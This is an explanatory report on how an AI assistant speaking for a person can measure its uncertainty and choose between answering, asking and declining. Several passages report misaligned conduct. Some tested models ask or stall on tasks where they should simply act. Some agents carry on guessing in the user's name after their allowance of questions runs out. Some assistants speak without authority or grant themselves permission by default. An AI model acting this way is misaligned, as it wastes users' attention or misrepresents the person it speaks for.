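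A model simulating a person may also answer questions that the person could not. In *KnowledgeGain* (2026), real readers of science news answered "don't know" to 24.1 per cent of test questions, while models playing readers never did. Adding an explicit "don't know" option raised the models' rate to 38.6 per cent, well above the readers' rate. If a model would never answer "don't know", getting the same answer from it twenty times is weak evidence of knowledge.

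#### Filling the gaps in several ways

*Decomposing Uncertainty* describes a method for ambiguous questions that can be adapted to an incomplete record. The model writes several clarifications, such as "the product still has known bugs" and "the team has fixed every known bug", and answers separately with each one added to the prompt. If the answers are confident within each version but differ sharply between versions, most of the uncertainty comes from the missing fact. The calculation uses the entropy formula above, with the clarifications as the possible new facts. Of the five methods, only this one directly estimates whether asking would help.

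The method depends on which gaps the model identifies and how it fills them. If none of the model's clarifications mentions the February trade fair, the method misses the uncertainty the fair creates. If the model fills every gap with details that fit its default opinion, the answers will all agree and hide any uncertainty. Unlikely clarifications make a well-supported answer look doubtful unless the model gives them little weight.

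#### Reading the model's activations

An internal probe uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency* cites research that found that signals of accuracy and stated confidence lie along unrelated directions in the activations. A probe might therefore detect signs of a likely error that don't affect the confidence percentage the model writes.

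A common kind of probe measures only how far a case lies from the classifier's dividing line. This distance isn't a probability, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that it is not a meaningful confidence score. Training a probe to estimate uncertainty about a person also requires many predictions about people, paired with those people's real answers. A probe trained on factual questions may detect when the model is unsure of a capital city but miss a confident guess about Maya.

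### Expected calibration error and the risk–coverage curve

Whichever method produces the numbers, a developer has to compare them with real answers. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts predictions into groups, or bins, with similar confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Here *N* is the total number of predictions and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. Suppose Maya's assistant predicts her answers to ten questions.

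| Confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points | 0.050 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 66.7% | 3.3 points | 0.010 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 points | 0 |

The ECE is 0.06, so on average confidence differs from accuracy by six percentage points. This figure is rough because there are so few questions. One more right answer in the top group would raise that group's accuracy to 100 per cent and change the assistant from overconfident to underconfident, but the ECE would still be 0.06.

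The *risk–coverage curve* shows what happens if the assistant answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold *t*:

coverage(*t*) = questions answered ÷ all questions

risk(*t*) = wrong answers ÷ questions answered.

With a threshold of 90 per cent, the assistant answers five of the ten questions and gets one wrong, so its coverage is 50 per cent and its risk is 20 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 70 per cent raises coverage to 80 per cent and risk to 25 per cent. If the assistant answers every question, its risk is 30 per cent.

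An assistant can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the assistant had rated every answer at 70 per cent, its ECE would have been zero, because it got seven of the ten right. But identical ratings would have given it no way to tell which answers to withhold, so its expected risk would have been 30 per cent at any coverage. An assistant whose confidence is far too high can still tend to rate its correct answers above its wrong ones, and a developer can often correct the ratings afterwards.

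The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of "yes" and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

### What confidence scores add for real people

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, asked an early version of this question. They gave models a short description of a real person and had them choose which of two responses that person preferred and rate their certainty from 1 to 100. They counted predictions with a certainty of at least 80 as confident. The descriptions were often *sparse*, meaning that they contained little relevant information, as when a model is told that someone is a doctor and has to guess which drink she likes.

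The table gives the results for GPT-4, the strongest model tested. OpinionQA contains survey questions, and PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot replies.

| Data and description | Confident predictions | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, full description | 480 of 3,015 | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| OpinionQA, least useful fact only | 10 of 3,015 | 40.0% | 58.9% |
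| PRISM, full description | 120 of 991 | 90.8% | 70.3% |
| PRISM, least useful fact only | 92 of 995 | 88.0% | 71.1% |

On OpinionQA with full descriptions, answering only when confident would have cut the risk from 37 to 20 per cent but reduced coverage to 16 per cent. When the researchers removed nearly all the useful information, GPT-4 was confident in only ten cases, as it should be if its uncertainty estimate is good.

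On PRISM, by contrast, removing the information made little difference to either confidence or accuracy. This is probably because one of the two replies was better for almost anyone, so GPT-4's confidence had little to do with the person described. Self-assessment can also fail, as it did with the weaker models. GPT-3.5 was confident about 2,890 of 2,992 survey answers and got 56.8 per cent of them right, compared with 57.8 per cent of the other 102.

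People judging strangers did about as well as GPT-4 overall. On 300 of the survey questions, the majority vote of three crowd workers was right 63.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3 per cent of the time. When they were confident, the crowd workers were right on 30 of 42 questions and GPT-4 on 38 of 48.

#### Predicting likes in Luxembourg

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on user reactions from the Luxembourgish news site RTL.lu. The models saw between 3 and 72 comments that a user had liked or disliked, then predicted whether the user would like or dislike the next one. The study used the token probabilities of the two possible answers as the measure of confidence. The test covered 13,759 reactions by 783 users. The table shows the results for Ministral 3 8B, a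 small open-weight model.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's past share of likes | 59.0% | 0.064 | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.200 | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B, after training on the task | 75.8% | 0.006 | 78.3% | 66.2% |

The off-the-shelf model was less accurate and worse calibrated than a simple count of the user's past likes. Its Brier score was 0.294, worse than always predicting 50 per cent. It was almost as confident when wrong as when right, so a confidence threshold would have done little to filter out its mistakes. The smaller 3B version was less accurate but better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.165.

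Schwager and colleagues then trained the model on reactions from 3,247 other users. This nearly eliminated its calibration error and made its confidence more informative, although its confidence in its wrong answers still averaged 66 per cent. Before training, longer histories had made the model more accurate but less confident; after training, they increased both accuracy and confidence. These results cover only one family of models and one website, and liking a comment is much simpler than taking a position on a product launch.

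#### A twin that answers only when confident

Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, used GPT-4o to build digital twins of 88 survey workers from their demographics and their answers to three questionnaires. Each twin then predicted the worker's answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale. The twin filled in an answer only if the answer's token probability was above 75 per cent, and left the remaining questions to the worker.

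The twins answered 51.1 per cent of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points. On the questions they left to their owners, their hidden predictions were off by an average of 1.47 points, and the average error over all questions was 1.22. The token probabilities therefore helped the twins choose which questions to answer. But an average error of almost one point is large when the difference between "slightly agree" and "neutral" matters, and declining about half the questions reduced the error by only a fifth.

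#### Correcting the answer itself

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, correct a twin's answers using what its owner has said about other questions. Twins can answer any question, so the method first learns from a group of twins how their answers to the new question relate to their answers to old ones. If twins who want longer testing also tend to favour a delay, it learns to give weight to the question about testing. It then applies the same weights to Maya's own answers to the old questions. The simplest version is a linear formula:

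predicted answer = *β*₁ × old answer 1 + *β*₂ × old answer 2 + …

The method uses weights *β* from the twins and old answers from the person. Each twin can be wrong about its owner as long as the twins as a group have roughly the right relationships between questions.

The uncorrected twins' film ratings had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings of 500 people. Putting each person's other ratings into the prompt raised it to 0.406, and the best version of SYN-DIGITS reached 0.516 with the same information. The researchers also tried the method on Twin-2K-500, a survey of 2,058 Americans for whom an earlier project had built twins in thirteen ways. The best version raised the correlation by 11 to 417 per cent, depending on how the twins were built.

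The largest percentage gain started from a correlation of only 0.058, for twins from a model trained on other participants' answers. Correction raised it to 0.299, the highest corrected result of the thirteen, but that still accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation between people. The method also fails if the twins relate questions in ways that people don't, for example if they treat wanting more tests as support for a delay when most engineers would rather test faster.

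Fan and colleagues call this "calibration", but stress that they mean correcting the answers themselves, not the model's confidence in them. SYN-DIGITS might give Maya's assistant a better guess about the launch, but the assistant would still need another way to decide whether the guess is good enough to use.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses confidence scores to build a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. If the set for "Does Maya support the delay?" contains only "yes", the method has excluded "no". If it contains both, the assistant can't tell which is true.

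The literature calls the share of sets that contain the true answer "coverage". The term *set coverage* avoids confusion with the share of questions an agent answers. For a set coverage of 1 − *α*, the usual version has four steps:

1. Collect *n* questions that Maya has answered herself and that played no part in building the assistant. Have the assistant predict each answer.
2. Give each prediction a surprise score, which is 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to Maya's real answer.
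3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number *k* = ⌈(1 − *α*)(*n* + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, compute the same score for every possible answer and keep each answer that doesn't exceed the threshold.

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses this rule for models that judge other models' responses. The rule works with any score, but a poor score leaves more answers in the set. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) bases the score on agreement across samples and uses the threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) bases the score on the model's internal representations instead. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) asks a multiple-choice question again with only the remaining options.

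#### Why nine answers are the minimum

At 90 per cent set coverage and with nine past answers, *k* = ⌈0.9 × 10⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. Suppose that score is 0.60 and the assistant puts "yes" at 85 per cent for a new question. "Yes" scores 0.15 and stays in the set, while "no" scores 0.85 and drops out. If the assistant had put "yes" at only 55 per cent, the scores would have been 0.45 and 0.55, and both answers would have stayed.

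With eight past answers, *k* = ⌈0.9 × 9⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so the method has to keep every possible answer, however confident the assistant is. This is because, if the new question resembles the old ones, Maya's answer to it is as likely as any of the eight past answers to be the most surprising. That chance is one in nine, which is higher than the permitted error of one in ten. A ninth past answer would lower it to exactly one in ten.

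In general, the method needs at least (1 − *α*) ÷ *α* past answers before it can exclude anything, which is 4 for a coverage of 80 per cent, 19 for 95 per cent and 99 for 99 per cent. With only the minimum number, a single unusual answer can change the result. If one of Maya's past answers had scored 0.90, that score would have become the threshold, and "no" would have stayed in the set.

The method is also limited on open-ended questions, because its candidate answers are samples of the model's output and no threshold can recover an answer that the model never produced. *Beyond Surface Statistics* explains that a finite number of samples therefore sets a minimum on the error rate the method can guarantee.

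An assistant with 90 per cent set coverage, meaning that 90 per cent of its sets contain the true answer, can be right less often than that when it gives a definite answer. On yes-or-no questions, a set with both answers always contains the true one. Suppose 60 of 100 sets contain both answers and the other 40 contain one answer each, which is right in 30 cases. Set coverage is 90 per cent, but an assistant that spoke only when its set had a single answer would be wrong in 10 of 40 cases.

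#### New questions and unusual people

The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. Maya's past answers may mostly concern meeting times, which the assistant predicts easily, so no surprise score exceeds 0.20. If the assistant then gives "yes" a probability of 85 per cent on a question about the launch, the method excludes "no". But the low threshold shows only that the assistant is reliable about meetings, and its estimate for the launch may be close to a guess.

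The same problem arises when Maya changes her mind over time, or when her past answers aren't typical. For example, if an assistant learns her real answer only when she replies, its record covers the questions she found easy or urgent. Restricting the calibration to recent questions about product decisions would make the comparison fairer, but she may have answered fewer than nine of those.

A developer could get around the shortage by pooling answers from many users, but the guarantee would then hold only on average across them. In a group of 100 people, the set might include the person's actual answer 95 per cent of the time for the 80 with common views and only 70 per cent of the time for the 20 with unusual views, which still averages 90 per cent. The minority would be misrepresented three times as often as the guarantee allows, and the overall figure would not show it. This is a realistic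 worry because the twins in Peng's studies were less accurate for some groups than others.

A social scientist whom Chan and colleagues interviewed asked for a stricter standard: "95% accurate, for everyone, not 99% for some and 89% for others". Checking it requires enough answers from each person to measure that person's error rate. Even then, set coverage calculated from Maya's answers alone is an average over her questions, so it can be high when the agent predicts many meetings correctly but is often wrong about product decisions.

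## Choosing between answering, asking and declining

Suppose Maya's assistant has a well-calibrated estimate that it is 90 per cent likely to be right about her view. Whether it should answer her colleague still depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and how much trouble it would be to ask Maya.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's answer matches Maya's own, *L* the cost of misstating her view, and *q* the cost of asking her. If the assistant answers, it misstates her view with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. It should answer only if that is less than the cost of asking:

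(1 − *p*) × *L* < *q*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *q* ÷ *L*.

Suppose that asking Maya a question causes her 1 unit of trouble, ordering her the wrong sandwich causes 3, and giving a false report about the launch causes 20. To act without asking, the assistant needs to be about 67 per cent confident about the sandwich and more than 95 per cent confident about the launch. At 90 per cent confidence, it should order the sandwich, because the expected trouble is only 0.3 units, but ask about the launch, because the expected trouble from answering is 2 units.

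Many systems ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Value of Information* that such a threshold ignores the stakes, so developers have to retune it for every kind of task.

The rule also depends on accurate confidence figures. If an assistant that claims 95 per cent confidence is right only 80 per cent of the time, the average loss from its answers about the launch is 4, four times the loss from asking a question. The loss of 20 assigned to a wrong answer is itself a judgement, and it should include the colleague's losses as well as Maya's.

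Declining can do harm too, so the assistant should pick whichever of the three options does the least. If a market researcher asks what Maya thinks of a brand of coffee, declining does almost no harm, and the assistant doesn't need to tell Maya about the request. If a colleague needs her view for a meeting, declining holds up the work, so asking her is usually better.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

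At exactly 95 per cent confidence, the rule makes answering and asking about the launch equally good, because a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 has the same expected loss as a certain loss of 1. Many people would nevertheless choose the certain loss over the risk of losing 20.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate. Both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and both think they have a 50 per cent chance of getting a table there. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the dull one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which restaurant to choose for each of them. Kate's attitude is common. In the Holt and Laury lottery experiments that the paper cites, between 56 and 81 per cent of participants were averse to risk.

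If Maya is like Kate, her assistant could give more weight to the worst outcome. Doubling the penalty for a misstatement to 40 would raise the required confidence from 95 to 97.5 per cent.

Whether an assistant should adopt its client's attitude to risk depends on what kind of agent it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a tool, which people use to get a good result, from a representative, which also communicates its client's views and acts in the client's place. A tool for managing savings might reasonably take more risk than a nervous client would, if that leaves the client better off. A representative should usually defer to the client, because taking a gamble the client wouldn't take misrepresents the client even if the gamble succeeds.

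Deferring to Maya is difficult when the assistant doesn't know her attitude to risk. Methods of measuring such attitudes often give inconsistent results, and Park's twins could not predict what people did with money. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should decide for them using the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. An assistant following this rule would set a high penalty for misstatements until Maya lowers it.

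Maya's attitude also can't settle how much risk her colleague should bear. She may not mind if people occasionally get her opinion wrong, but a colleague who books a factory because of a false "yes" never agreed to that risk.

### Missing authority as a veto

All of this assumes that the assistant has permission to answer. Suppose it doesn't, but is 99.9 per cent sure of Maya's view. The expected cost of a misstatement is only 0.02, so the cost rule would favour answering. But, as with Maya's private note about March, being right doesn't give the assistant permission to speak.

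Adding a penalty of, say, 10 for speaking without permission would not fix this, because the assistant would still speak whenever it estimated the harm of staying silent at more than 10. A colleague could push the estimate above 10 by writing that the whole project depends on an answer today.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026) treats authorisation as a limit that no benefit can outweigh. In its model, the agent keeps a ledger of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified event, such as the user giving or withdrawing consent, changes the ledger. The agent may estimate whether the user would be willing to give permission, but that estimate doesn't count as permission. Before weighing benefits and drawbacks, the agent discards every action outside the ledger and any that carries too high a chance of severe harm. It is always permitted to stay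 silent, and may also be permitted to ask for authorisation.

An agent also needs permission for the specific step it is about to take. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes an "authority gap", which exists when the next step would create a real commitment and the user hasn't clearly approved that exact step. In Maya's case, the assistant should ask "May I tell him?" before it tries to work out her opinion.

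### When a question is worth asking

Now suppose Maya has authorised the assistant to answer questions about the launch, and the assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that she supports the delay. Assign a loss of 20 to a misstatement and a loss of 4 to declining, because the colleague would then have to chase her. Saying "yes" has an expected loss of 6 and saying "no" has one of 14, so declining is best if the assistant can't ask anyone.

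A question's value is the average amount by which the reply would reduce that loss of 4. The table compares three questions.

| Question | Effect of the possible replies | What the assistant would then do | Average cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Maya: do you support the delay? | Her view becomes certain | Report it | 0 | 4 |
| To an engineer: are there still known bugs? | The estimate moves to 90% or 50%, with equal chances | Say "yes" at a cost of 2, or decline at a cost of 4 | 3 | 1 |
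| To Maya: did you like the long testing phase last year? | The estimate moves to 78% or 62%, with equal chances | Decline either way | 4 | 0 |

If each question carries a penalty of 1, only the first is clearly worth asking, since the second's benefit only equals the penalty. The third would reduce the assistant's uncertainty about Maya, but it has no value here because no reply would change what the assistant does.

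*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this calculation to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Dong and colleagues had language models carry it out. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and writes several closed questions. It simulates the replies to each question, re-estimates the probabilities, and asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking it. If no question's value exceeds its penalty, the model acts. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

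A later test was less favourable. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, adapted the method for customer-service tasks with simulated users and compared it with letting agents ask freely. The adapted method earned less task reward (47.4 against 49.4 out of 100) and took slightly more of the users' attention. A model acting as judge rated its questions less valuable on these tasks, but more valuable on a separate set of research tasks. One possible reason for the weaker customer-service results is that the adapted version scored how much a question would reveal about the user's needs, so it could favour questions like the third one in the table.

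#### What a question costs the person

Giving every question the same penalty of 1 is a simplification, because some questions bother users more than others. Zhang and colleagues give each question a penalty of 1, plus as much as 1 more for being hard to read and as much as 1 more for being avoidable. A question is fully justified only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Asking Maya when her holiday starts would fail the second condition, since the assistant has her calendar. When human annotators compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgement of which took more effort matched this measure 75 per cent of the time.

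The researchers then limited eight models to between one and three questions per task. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by 36 to 73 per cent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 per cent of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13 per cent, with little loss of reward.

An agent that speaks for someone should decline to answer once it reaches this kind of limit on questions. In the experiment, an agent that had used up its questions carried on without the answer. If Maya's assistant did the same, it would be guessing in her name.

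### When every possible preference leads to the same action

The assistant sometimes doesn't need to know what Maya prefers, even if the preference is relevant to the task. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule for recognising these cases: if at least one action is acceptable under every preference consistent with the record, the agent should take such an action without asking. In symbols, it should act if the intersection

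∩ Γ(*p*), taken over every *p* consistent with the record,

contains at least one action, where *p* is a complete set of preferences and Γ(*p*) is the set of actions acceptable under it.

In one of their examples, four people are choosing an apartment together. They have agreed to compare the worst rank each apartment gets from anyone and pick the apartment whose worst rank is best. The table shows how each person ranks the apartments, with 1 as the favourite.

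| | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Resident 4 | Lowest placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Apartment 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Apartment 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Apartment 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Apartment 1 wins. Suppose the agent knows everything in the table except whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. Apartment 1 still wins if those two are swapped, so the agent should choose it without asking. If the agent instead doesn't know whether Resident 1 prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 2, it has to ask, because swapping those two makes Apartment 2 the winner.

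A third situation arises when no apartment meets the residents' limits on rent and commuting time. Learning more about their preferences won't help, so the agent should propose the smallest change that makes a choice possible, such as a higher limit on rent. Li and colleagues call this relaxing a constraint.

The shared-action rule does not depend on how likely each preference is. If there were a 1 per cent chance that Maya opposed the delay, the assistant would have to ask under the shared-action rule but could answer under the cost rule, at an expected cost of 0.2. The shared-action rule is therefore safer when the assistant can't trust its own probabilities.

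It also applies differently to actions and statements. The agent in the example may rent Apartment 1, but it can't tell the landlord that Resident 1 prefers it to Apartment 3. Similarly, the assistant can say "Maya supports March" only if she does, but it can say "I've passed your question on to her" whatever she thinks, if it has done so.

#### How well models follow the rule

Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, allocating objects, and matching two groups of people. They paired tasks that had the same kind of uncertainty, so that the right decision was to act in one and to ask a question or relax a constraint in the other. They used exact algorithms to determine the right decision. A model that asked a question or relaxed a constraint every time, and always chose correctly between the two when one was needed, would have got half of the decisions right but failed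 every pair.

GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57 per cent of tasks and got both halves right in 85.56 per cent of pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. It failed on 14 per cent of those tasks, but on less than 1 per cent of the tasks that needed an intervention. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on tasks where it should have acted.

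The models Hosseini tested were not cautious enough when they compared packages of goods, whereas those Li and colleagues tested were too cautious. The prompts probably explain part of this difference. Li and colleagues explicitly gave models the option to ask, and a similar option made Claude overcautious in one of Hosseini's tests.

The format of the answer mattered a lot. The researchers repeated half of the tasks with exact instructions on what a response must contain, written in JSON, a standard format for structured data. In a third version, they also asked for evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. A response was fully correct only if it had the right decision and a usable action, question or repair.

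| Model and instructions | Right decision | Both in a pair right | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, original | 92.6% | 85.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, exact format | 94.6% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, format and evidence | 97.6% | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, original | 85.7% | 74.1% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, exact format | 90.6% | 81.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, format and evidence | 94.2% | 88.7% | 91.8% |
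| Gemini 3.1 Pro, original | 92.1% | 84.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, exact format | 95.8% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, format and evidence | 97.0% | 94.0% | 97.0% |

Much of the jump in fully correct responses reflects unclear instructions rather than poor reasoning. In the main test, Astra recognised all 720 cases that needed a relaxed constraint, but none of its responses passed because it left out or misplaced an entry that the original wording hadn't clearly requested. The improvement in its decisions is harder to explain this way, since the software could already read all of Astra's responses. A developer could apply this by having an assistant write down what it would do for each reply Maya might give before it decides whether to ask her.

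These tasks are puzzles with complete rules and only a few possible preferences. Maya's record doesn't list every opinion she might hold, so her assistant would first have to work out the possibilities, and it could miss one.

### Questions that pay off later

A question that isn't worth asking for one task may be worth asking if the answer will help with several. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller's preferred seat. Suppose asking reduces the value of the agent's help by 0.15, and knowing the answer adds 0.05 to the value of each booking. An agent that considers only the current booking will never ask, but over four bookings the answer adds 0.20. The agent should ask if it expects more than 0.15 ÷ 0.05 = 3 later uses.

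Wang and colleagues tested this with invented users who each had 27 attributes, such as a preferred seat or a hotel budget, many initially hidden. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth learning were worth it only because they would be used repeatedly. An agent that judged questions only by how much they would help with the current task learned 5.1 per cent of these preferences, while one that also estimated later uses learned 80.3 per cent.

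Learning more of these preferences wasn't always better. A comparison program that knew the hidden answers and all the future tasks acquired only 44.9 per cent of them, so the agent probably asked about many that didn't help enough to offset the penalty for asking. Across all users and ten tasks, the agent's advantage after that penalty was small (6.755 against 6.664) and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage was significant over 20 tasks for the users who had such preferences. An agent that asked about everything scored 4.918, worse than the 6.289 for one that asked nothing.

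For Maya's assistant, permissions are a good subject for this kind of question. Asking "May I tell colleagues when you're away?" could prevent dozens of later interruptions, whereas her opinion of one launch has few later uses and soon goes out of date. The assistant can also wait to ask until the subject comes up, since the comparison program never needed to learn one of these preferences before first using it.

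### People who haven't decided yet

Asking works only if the person has an answer. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin point out that most agents assume their users already know what they want. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can't state a preferred lug depth if she has never heard of lugs, the ridges on the sole. She may be able to name a price straight away, but need examples to know which style she likes and an explanation to form a view about lugs.

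They checked this with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each participant received questions about ten features and could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 per cent after an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which simulated shoppers gradually form preferences for clothes, films or books. An agent talks to a shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, and it succeeds if the shopper picks the right one. None of the five models tested, all since superseded, succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but 27.6 per cent when it had to help the shopper form them. The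 models asked many questions and showed examples, but gave almost no explanations.

If Maya hasn't decided about March, her assistant could similarly show her the latest test results or set out what each launch date would involve. But its choice of what to show could steer her. The sweater study measured whether participants stated a preference after receiving help, not whether different examples would have changed that preference. The assistant should therefore give Maya the case for each date and let her decide.

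### When the principal can't be reached

Suppose Maya is on a long flight and her colleague's meeting starts in an hour. Waiting could do more harm than usual, but it leaves the assistant free to act later, whereas the assistant can't take back a message that the colleague has read out to the meeting. The assistant can begin with steps it can undo, such as saving a draft or provisionally reserving a time for Maya and the colleague to talk. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that pauses for an extra check just before it changes a company's records. The equivalent moment for Maya's assistant is just before it sends a message.

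Maya's silence doesn't give the assistant permission. According to *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents, an "unavailable channel, expired question, or cancellation is not approval." The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) does allow an agent to ask a question with a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. This default is safe for Maya if it commits her to nothing, or if she chose it herself ("If you can't reach me, say I'm undecided"). The assistant would be giving itself permission if it wrote to her, "I'll say yes unless I hear from you by three."

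The assistant can also escalate the question to someone else with the power to settle it. In *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, a question still unanswered when the waiting time runs out stays open and goes to a supervisor, while unrelated work continues. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise suspends the action until a higher authority replies.

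Escalating a question to someone else helps only if that person can supply what is missing. Maya's manager may be able to set the launch date without her, but can't say what she thinks of it. A deputy she has named may be able to speak for her. The assistant should therefore note whether it lacks evidence or authority, because that determines whom it should contact.

### The reply to Maya's colleague

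In the original case, the assistant may handle only scheduling emails, and nothing in the record shows what Maya thinks about March. The missing authority already rules out a "yes" or a "no". If the colleague is called Tom, the assistant can first write to Maya:

> Tom is asking whether you support delaying the launch to March. Should I tell him yes, no or that you haven't decided, or would you rather answer him yourself?

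This message asks for her view and for permission to share it in a single question. It is worth the interruption because each possible reply leads to a different action. The assistant can then write to Tom:

> This is Maya's AI assistant. I can't speak for her on the launch date, so this isn't a yes or a no. I've sent her your question. If you'd like to discuss it with her, I can find a time for you both.

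Every statement in the reply is true whatever Maya thinks, and her instruction about scheduling covers the offer to find a time. The reply leaves out her remark about bugs, which Tom might take as support for the delay. It also doesn't promise that she will answer before his meeting. If she is still on her flight when the meeting starts, Tom can record her view as unknown.

A different record would call for a different response.

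| What the record contains | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| A private note from yesterday in favour of March, but permission only for scheduling | Send Tom the same reply, and ask Maya, "May I tell Tom that you support March?" |
| Permission to answer questions about the launch, but nothing about her view | Tell Tom that it is checking with her, and ask her what she thinks |
| The same permission, an old remark about bugs, and a recent message about the February trade fair | Tell Tom that it is checking, and ask Maya whether the trade fair rules out March for her |
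| The same permission, and a message from this morning that she is waiting for test results before deciding | Tell Tom, "Maya hasn't decided yet. She's waiting for the test results." |

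## Marking guesses and letting the person correct them

Suppose Maya replies to her assistant from the airport: "Give Tom your best guess if it helps, but make sure he knows it's a guess." The assistant may now share an estimate, but it still has to word it so that Tom doesn't write it down as her vote.

### Quotation, paraphrase, inference and prediction

Tom can judge how far to rely on a statement about Maya only if he knows where it came from. Maya may have said it in those words, or the assistant may have reworded what she said, inferred it from a fact about her, or guessed what she would say.

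| Kind of statement | Example | What Tom learns |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Maya wrote, "I'd rather ship late than ship known bugs." | Her exact words |
| Paraphrase | "Maya has said that she prefers a late launch to one with known bugs." | Her meaning, in words the assistant chose |
| Inference | "Maya is on holiday for part of March, so she'll probably miss some launch meetings." | A fact about her and a conclusion the assistant drew from it |
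| Prediction | "Maya hasn't told me what she thinks of the delay. My guess is that she'd support it if there are still known bugs." | The assistant's estimate of an answer she hasn't given |

Quotations and paraphrases also need a date and a subject, because Maya's remark about bugs may be three years old and about another product. An inference should come with the fact behind it so that Tom can check the reasoning. If the agent is predicting Maya's answer, it should say that she hasn't given one.

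The assistant should also write about Maya in the third person. If it sends "I'd support the delay if there are still bugs" from her account, Tom will think Maya said this, when it is only the assistant's prediction.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a written rule of this kind. The agents had to attribute views to the person they represented, but only views the person had expressed. They could say what they thought the person would want, but they couldn't accept or reject a proposal. If an argument seemed likely to change the person's mind, the agent had to say that it might, not that it had.

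Software can enforce part of such a rule. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that chooses its wording based on both its confidence in a claim and the claim's source. If the system inferred the claim, it declines to state it when its confidence is below 0.40 and hedges it otherwise. Without information about the source, it would state the same claim without a hedge at a confidence of 0.75 or above. The software, not the model, assigns the source label, as with the typed memories described earlier. However, the system's templates introduce the user's statements with "I believe" and don't name the user as the source, so Tom couldn't tell Maya's words from the assistant's opinion.

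### How people read labels and hedges

There seems to be no published experiment on how people read hedged or attributed statements from an agent that speaks for someone else. The closest evidence is about AI labels and confidence ratings in other settings.

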